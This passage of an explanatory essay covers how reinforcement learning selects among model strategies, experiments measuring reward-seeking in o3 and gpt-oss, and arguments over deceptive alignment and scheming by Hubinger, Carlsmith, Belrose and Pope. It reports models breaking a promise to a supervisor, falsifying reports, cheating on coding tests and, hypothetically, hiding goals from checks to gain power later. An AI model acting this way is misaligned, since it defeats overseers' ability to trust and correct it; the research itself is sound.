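Suppose the two successful methods in the earlier tie are an aligned motive and a misaligned one. If the aligned motive starts at 30 percent and the misaligned one at 10, the model at t = 100 acts on the aligned motive 96.4 percent of the time. If the starting percentages are swapped, the figure is 3 percent. The average reward follows the same curve in both cases, so a developer could not use it to tell the cases apart.

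Barzdukas and colleagues built language models with this structure. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts from two characters, Alice and Bob, responding to multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions were used under both labels. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model imitated each character about half the time.

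The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original Gemma's 65 percent, while its accuracy under label B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training only on label B made the model answer as Bob instead, with the opposite effect on accuracy.

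On label A, Alice earns reward and Bob earns none, so the shift to Alice has an equilibrium explanation. It holds for any starting model that sometimes answers as Alice. The refusals under label B have no equilibrium explanation, because the reinforcement learning included no questions with that label. We can explain them only by the earlier fine-tuning, which tied refusal under label B to success under label A.

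In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of 20 characters, one for each way to answer correctly under three of six labels and refuse under the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answers under exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on those labels and fell to zero on the others. In another version, the labels were years, and each character refused questions dated after its own cutoff. The model first answered mostly as the character with a 2024 cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved it to the characters with those cutoffs, but its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

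The mixture equation also predicts the size of the change. If the model uses Alice twice as often after training, and Alice is unchanged, accuracy under label A should double. When the researchers sampled answers from the model's probabilities, accuracy rose from about 30 to 60 percent. Their main figure of 40 percent came from always choosing the most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture.

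These models are deliberately artificial, and training under one label did not always change the mixture equally under the other. In a version where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, training on label B produced a model that always used Chinese under that label but sometimes returned to English under label A.

### Models that side with their grader

A model that tries to do what users want and a reward-seeking model, which tries to do what the grader rewards, behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believe about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

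The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides, about what different authorities prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in code, while users prefer explicit loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the compact style more than the second, the model is following the grader's supposed preference over the users'. Documents about the grader alone would not show this, because a model might infer that users want the same thing.

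The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did so.

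They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results for pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some other tasks.

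Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
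|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's supposed coding preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

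Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a natural result of scaling up reinforcement learning, since it earns high reward under almost any reward function. This would be an equilibrium explanation, and the o3 results fit it, but they come from a single run. They would also fit a case where two strategies earned equal reward and siding with the grader happened to be more common early in training. Repeated runs from the same model would show whether sampling luck matters, and runs from different models would show how much the result depends on the starting model.

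*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always lead to measurable reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in both their starting models and their training tasks, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters.

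### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a more general way to study such changes. A trait can spread because it helps earn reward, or because it happens to accompany something else that does. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

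An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Variety here means the number of environments, each of which is a type of task together with its grader. In each environment, the model reasons about its reward in a share q of its responses. Those responses earn X on average and the others earn Y, so the average reward is qX + (1 − q)Y. The policy gradient raises the score behind q at a rate of

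q(1 − q)(X − Y)

Reward-seeking spreads if it earns more reward on average than the model's other methods, but it spreads slowly while the model rarely uses it. Meanwhile, the other methods earn more and more reward because the model practices them more often. If they overtake reward-seeking before it has become common, reward-seeking declines.

Training on more environments can change which strategy wins. Suppose reasoning about reward transfers fully from one environment to another, while each alternative is a local trick that works in only one. With 100 environments and a fixed amount of training, each local trick gets a hundredth of the practice, but reward-seeking benefits from all of it. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to have the same chance of winning. A log-log plot of the number of environments reward-seeking needs to win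 against its initial probability is close to a straight line.

This scaling law describes the border of a basin of attraction. More varied training lets reward-seeking win from a wider range of starting models, so the explanation needs less information about the starting model. But for any given number of environments, the starting model matters if its initial q is near the border. The law assumes that reasoning about reward initially earns higher reward on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives.

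Strategies other than seeking reward can also work in many environments. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Trying to do what the user asked is another example. If it earns as much reward as seeking reward does, variety in the environments gives neither strategy an advantage, and the tie model suggests that the one more common at the start will win. The prediction about variety therefore does not settle whether some forecasts are right that training makes models deceptive.

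### What the toy models leave out

The results for the tie and the hack depend on the form of the update. If each score changed at the rate rᵢ − r̄, without the factor pᵢ, the two tied methods would keep their ratio of 3 to 1 forever. The hack would also gain on faithful work from the start and overtake it at about t = 10 instead of t = 209. Language models have billions of shared weights, and their training follows neither rule exactly. Geodesic lists other forms of the update as an open question.

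Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A standard form of this penalty, with strength β, has a single best policy, in which each strategy's probability is proportional to

(its initial probability) × e^(rᵢ/β)

The tied methods then end at their initial ratio of 3 to 1. With β = 0.1, the hack ends at 51 percent and faithful work at 49. This is an equilibrium explanation that includes the starting model, because the penalty keeps pulling training back toward it.

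The toy models also treat strategies as separate, but in a network, making one response more probable affects many others. The equation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes a coefficient for each pair of responses that measures how strongly reinforcing one changes the other. Reinforcing one of two equally rewarded strategies could therefore make the other more or less probable in ways that their probabilities alone do not predict.

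Geodesic's equation also assumes that every strategy exists at the start and that training only changes how often the model uses each one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. In its experiments, reinforcement learning caused only small internal changes, mainly in features related to formatting, and adjusting those features directly recovered around 80 percent of the improvement. Other researchers have found that long training can extend what a model can do. If so, some of the final strategies had no meaningful probability at the start, and the starting probabilities cannot fully explain the result.

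Researchers can test how a behaviour's initial probability affects the outcome by setting that probability before reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this by first training models to produce a particular sentence at a chosen rate. Geodesic suggests a similar experiment with a trait that doesn't affect reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins". If the softmax equation describes training well, a model that starts out using the word in 60 percent of its responses should use it more often after reinforcement learning, and one that starts at 40 percent should use it less often. If both rates stayed the same on average over many runs, that would count against the equation.

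## Forecasts of deceptive AI and the form of explanation they assume

Some AI safety researchers think training could produce a model that behaves well only to get through training with a goal of its own intact. They call this deceptive alignment. Such a model would earn the same reward as one that actually has the goals its developers intended, just as the different methods in the toy model of reinforcement learning earn equal reward. Forecasts of deceptive alignment therefore can't rely on reward alone. They depend on theories about what training produces, which include both equilibrium and causal-sequence explanations.

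In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls a deceptively aligned model a schemer. A schemer understands that it is in training, has a goal that extends beyond the current episode (the stretch of activity that training scores), and seeks high reward to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance that a model would be a schemer at about 25 percent if it is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and comes out of standard training on long, varied tasks.

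In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the researcher Evan Hubinger made the case for expecting deception twice. One version is for a world in which training runs can end in very different models depending on the path they take. The other is for a world in which similar runs converge on the same simple solution. In both, he assumes that the training tasks are so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Three kinds of model meet this condition:

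- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and does what the developers want so that training won't change it.

### The order in which a model learns

Hubinger's example is a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so the agent learned to go right. A rough substitute of this kind is a proxy. His argument for the world of diverging runs goes like this:

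1. Early in training, the model acquires proxies along with knowledge of the world.
2. Both bring diminishing returns, so training improves them together. The model comes to understand the training process while its proxies are still imperfect.
3. It now knows more about what the developers want than its own goals reflect, so a change that put this knowledge to use would improve its performance.
4. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. But a pointer is hard to get exactly right, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees and that turns out to be a person. Each error costs performance until training corrects it.
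5. Extending the proxies in time is simpler. A model that wanted coins in this episode now wants coins forever, and its existing ability to plan leads it to behave well until training is over.
6. Its performance no longer depends on what its goal is, so gradient descent stops correcting the goal.

This is a causal-sequence argument, because the outcome depends on the order of events. If the proxies had become perfect before the model understood its training, deception would have brought no improvement, and the model would have stayed aligned. Both end states are stable, and the order of events explains which one a run reaches.

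However, nothing in the six steps depends on the random seed. If diminishing returns work the same way in every run, nearly every run will go through the same steps and end in deception. The order of learning can therefore matter even when every run gives the same result. Carlsmith separates three questions: whether different initial weights would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would, and whether the result depends on training having to build a model piece by piece. Hubinger's argument requires only that the answer to the third question is yes.

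Carlsmith also doubts step 5. Gradient descent makes small changes, and each has to improve performance. A model that cares about coins for slightly longer than an episode may earn no more reward than before, in which case no gradient leads toward caring about them forever. Lenski's bacteria faced a similar obstacle before they evolved the ability to eat citrate. A model that simply wants reward in the current episode would perform as well as a schemer, and training might reach it more easily.

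### Comparing the finished models

For the scenario in which different training runs converge on similar models, Hubinger ignores the order of learning and asks which finished model training would favour. He considers two pressures, simplicity and speed.

A model is simpler, in this sense, when its algorithm takes less information to specify in its weights. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals. The internally aligned model has to contain a full description of what the developers want, and the corrigibly aligned model needs an accurate pointer to it. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. Its advantage in simplicity therefore grows as the developers' goal becomes more complex.

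The deceptive model is slower because it has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that developers can make much use of this difference in speed. He cites results from a translation task in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. This suggests that strong pressure to save computation makes models less useful.

This is an equilibrium argument. It applies to any starting point from which training reaches the favoured solution, and it does not describe the route. Hubinger leaned slightly toward this picture of training, though he described the two worlds as ends of a continuum and expected deception by default in both.

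Carlsmith uses the same form of argument and reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a model with a trillion weights knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. Picking one of them as a goal takes about 50 bits, so a simpler goal might free up 50 weights. Even a million freed weights would be only 0.0001 percent of the model. If the schemer's extra reasoning takes ten of the 10,000 steps the model can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1 percent of the available computation. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. The figures are invented, and equal percentages of the weights and the computation need not matter equally. But Hubinger's argument also depends on a comparison of this kind, as Fisher's depends on how much parents must invest in a son relative to a daughter.

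### Path dependence is several properties

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) divide path dependence into eight properties, including how much runs with different seeds vary, whether the results fall into distinct clusters, whether circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular function) learned early survive, and how strongly early interventions affect the final model. They group the properties because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated", but Carlsmith declines to assume this correlation.

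Examples from earlier sections show that two of the properties can occur in any combination. In the first three rows of the table, the outcome is the two-weight network's output for (1, −1), an input it was not trained on.

| Case | Do runs end alike? | Does an early check predict the end? |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay, widely spread starting weights | No | Yes |
| Weight decay and a long run | Yes | No |
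| No weight decay, all starting weights near zero | Yes | Yes |
| A rare coding hack that only some runs discover | No | No |

A single scale from low to high path dependence can represent only the first two rows. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency between runs and consistency over time trade off in this way.

Other properties can also occur separately. Runs may vary widely without forming clusters, as the two-weight networks do when their starting weights are spread out. The effect of an early intervention can also outlast the circuit it changed, if that circuit influenced what the network learned next.

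In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk doubted that one answer would hold for most training processes. Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies and added that developers might therefore be able to choose how much of it they get.

### Checks and interventions during training

Mid-training checks matter because a capable deceptive model might hide its goal from any test. Hubinger recommends examining models early, while they have only proxy goals and no reason to conceal them. The results are useful only if what developers find lasts until the end of training. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a run in which a component that forms late replaces earlier ones, removing any safety property that depended on them. They are especially concerned that general reasoning circuits could develop late and displace many specialized ones.

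*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the parts of a circuit in current language models tend to stabilize once its function has emerged, more so in larger models, but can shift significantly even late in training. Some apparent shifts may come from the measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled inputs, reworded prompts and changed settings to test a leading method for finding circuits, and found that the circuits it identified could vary a lot. Before concluding that a circuit has changed between two checkpoints, researchers should measure how much their results vary on a single checkpoint.

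Halfway through training, a developer might introduce examples designed to expose a bad proxy. This could redirect everything the model learns afterward, or it could make a shallow change that later training removes. A check immediately after the intervention would give the same result in both cases.

Two laboratories may use similar architectures and methods but differ in hundreds of details. If such details can change a model's goals, a safety result from one laboratory may not hold at another, even if both follow the same published training method. If they can't, a deceptive model at one laboratory gives all the others reason to expect the same from theirs. Repeating a run with new seeds at a single laboratory doesn't test whether these details matter, because they stay the same.

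### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith thinks some version of a counting argument underlies most other reasons to expect scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode. To do well without scheming, it has to want those coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as the goal extends beyond the episode and good behaviour now helps to achieve it. So schemers far outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

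This strict version works only if training is equally likely to select each of the models counted, so Carlsmith does not rely on it. He gives the example of Bob, whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which cuisine Bob likes, we can't infer much from that ratio about where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them.

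He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large number of scheming goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent halves the odds of a schemer, 100 steps make the odds even, and a large run may have more than a million steps. But a step can do this only if something in training favours non-schemers. The disadvantages of scheming during training therefore matter more to the forecast than the number of scheming goals.

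Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. For example, there are 100 million ways to pair two whole numbers below 10,000, and their sums can take 19,999 values. A network that has learned 992 of these additions could answer the rest in 19,999^99,999,008 ways, and in almost all of them nearly every answer is wrong. Yet in an experiment they cite, networks trained on 992 such problems learned to solve new ones.

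A network can fit its training data without generalizing. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded image classifiers for mistakes on images outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new images. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well, yet ordinary training consistently avoided these solutions.

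Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely unless we have a reason not to. For example, a tumbling die can point in any direction, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They also reject the idea that a model has a goal separate from its patterns of behaviour. Without such goals, there would be no list of them from which training could produce one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

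Belrose and Pope's reply refutes the strict counting argument, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Good performance on new addition problems is evidence about tasks where developers can check the answers, and a schemer would deliberately do well on those tasks too. Belrose and Pope need evidence beyond generalization on ordinary tests, about which goals training favours, to support a probability of scheming as low as 0.1 percent.

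Some participants revised their views during a discussion under the essay that continued until at least 2025. One had called the essay's core point important and underappreciated, but largely withdrew this praise after a comment by Steven Byrnes. One defence of counting was to weight each possibility by its simplicity. A simple function needs few of a network's parameters, and the rest can take many values, so many parameter settings produce it. This weighted count no longer predicts that networks fail at addition, but its defenders think it still favours misaligned goals, because developers would want few of the simple goals.

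A critic asked what the counting still added to the argument, noting that after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can be confident that a coin's bias is near 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. The critic also mentioned a study of the coin-collecting game, in which moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. One defender agreed that "you always need some kind of measure", meaning a rule for how much probability each set of possibilities gets. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the argument a general form in which the more numerous outcome is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. The count is then a default that evidence about training can override.

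### From a count to a probability

A forecast about training needs two things that a count of goals doesn't provide: the probability of each starting point s, and the chance that training from s leads to the outcome. Together they give

P(outcome) = the sum over all s of P(s) × P(outcome | s)

When the starting point determines the result, the probability of an outcome is the total probability of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. The number of possible outcomes of each kind may matter little, as Fisher's argument shows. Almost all possible sex ratios are uneven, but populations still evolve the even one.

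A single artificial neuron shows the effect of the measure. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Depending on its weights, it can implement 14 different rules. If the only training example requires a yes for the input (1, 1), seven of the rules fit. The table shows how often two of those seven occur when w₁, w₂ and b are drawn repeatedly from bell curves centred on zero and only the draws that fit the example are kept.

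| Rule | If all seven were equally likely | Same spread for w₁, w₂ and b | Much smaller spread for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 14% | 55% | 25% |
| Yes only when both inputs are 1 | 14% | 3% | almost 0% |

All three columns use the same list of rules and training example. Changing only the spread of b makes one rule less than half as common and almost eliminates the other. To say that "most" neurons that fit the example always answer yes, we have to specify how we drew their weights.

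The procedure in the table resembles a theory of training that Carlsmith describes. Chris Mingard and colleagues proposed that gradient descent acts roughly as if it repeatedly drew initial weights at random until a draw performed as well as the trained network. They found this to be a decent approximation in some settings. If it held generally, forecasters could ignore the path training takes.

In the two-weight network without weight decay, the random-sampling picture is exactly right. If both starting weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, their difference is statistically independent of their sum. Keeping only draws with a sum of 2 therefore gives the same spread of differences as gradient descent, which does not change the difference. Each run's output for (1, −1) still depends on its starting weights. This supports Carlsmith's point that differences between seeds, such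 as those among the BERT models, are compatible with the random-sampling picture, although Hubinger had used the two as evidence for opposite worlds.

The theory fails for this network when training uses weight decay and runs for a long time. Random draws would still give widely spread differences, but training would bring them all close to zero. The measure over starting points is the same in both cases, so a forecast also needs an account of the dynamics.

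### When every seed agrees but an early nudge works

One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another replied with an experiment on a small network that learned to separate two classes of points. When trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for about 100 steps and then without it, the network learned a different boundary than when trained without the penalty throughout. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

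Replication and sensitivity to a nudge can easily coexist. Suppose a network has one weight w and the loss

L = ¼(w² − 1)²

This landscape has valleys at w = 1 and w = −1, with a ridge at 0. If the starting weight comes from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0625, the ridge is eight standard deviations below the mean. Fewer than one seed in a quadrillion gives a starting weight below 0, so in practice every run ends at 1.

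Suppose the first five steps use different data, for which the loss is ½(w + 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, those steps move the weight from 0.5 to −0.11. Ordinary training then takes it to −1, an outcome that trying new seeds would never produce.

Someone interested only in the variation between seeds could reasonably say that this network has no path dependence. A developer who wants to change the outcome, or protect it from a bad batch of data, needs to know how far the run is from the ridge and which changes would push it across. Running more seeds won't provide that information. Even if 100 runs agree, up to about 3 percent of seeds could still give a different result, at 95 percent confidence.

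Choosing a measure is even harder for large models. When the starting point is a pretrained model, its weights reflect developers' decisions about data and methods, which are deliberate and often copied from one another, so a normal distribution doesn't describe them. The claim that most starting points lead to deception has no definite meaning until someone specifies which models and training recipes it covers and how likely each one is. Even if every seed of one recipe produced a schemer, a brief early intervention might be enough to prevent it, and a small change to the early data might produce a schemer from a recipe whose seeds had all produced trustworthy models.
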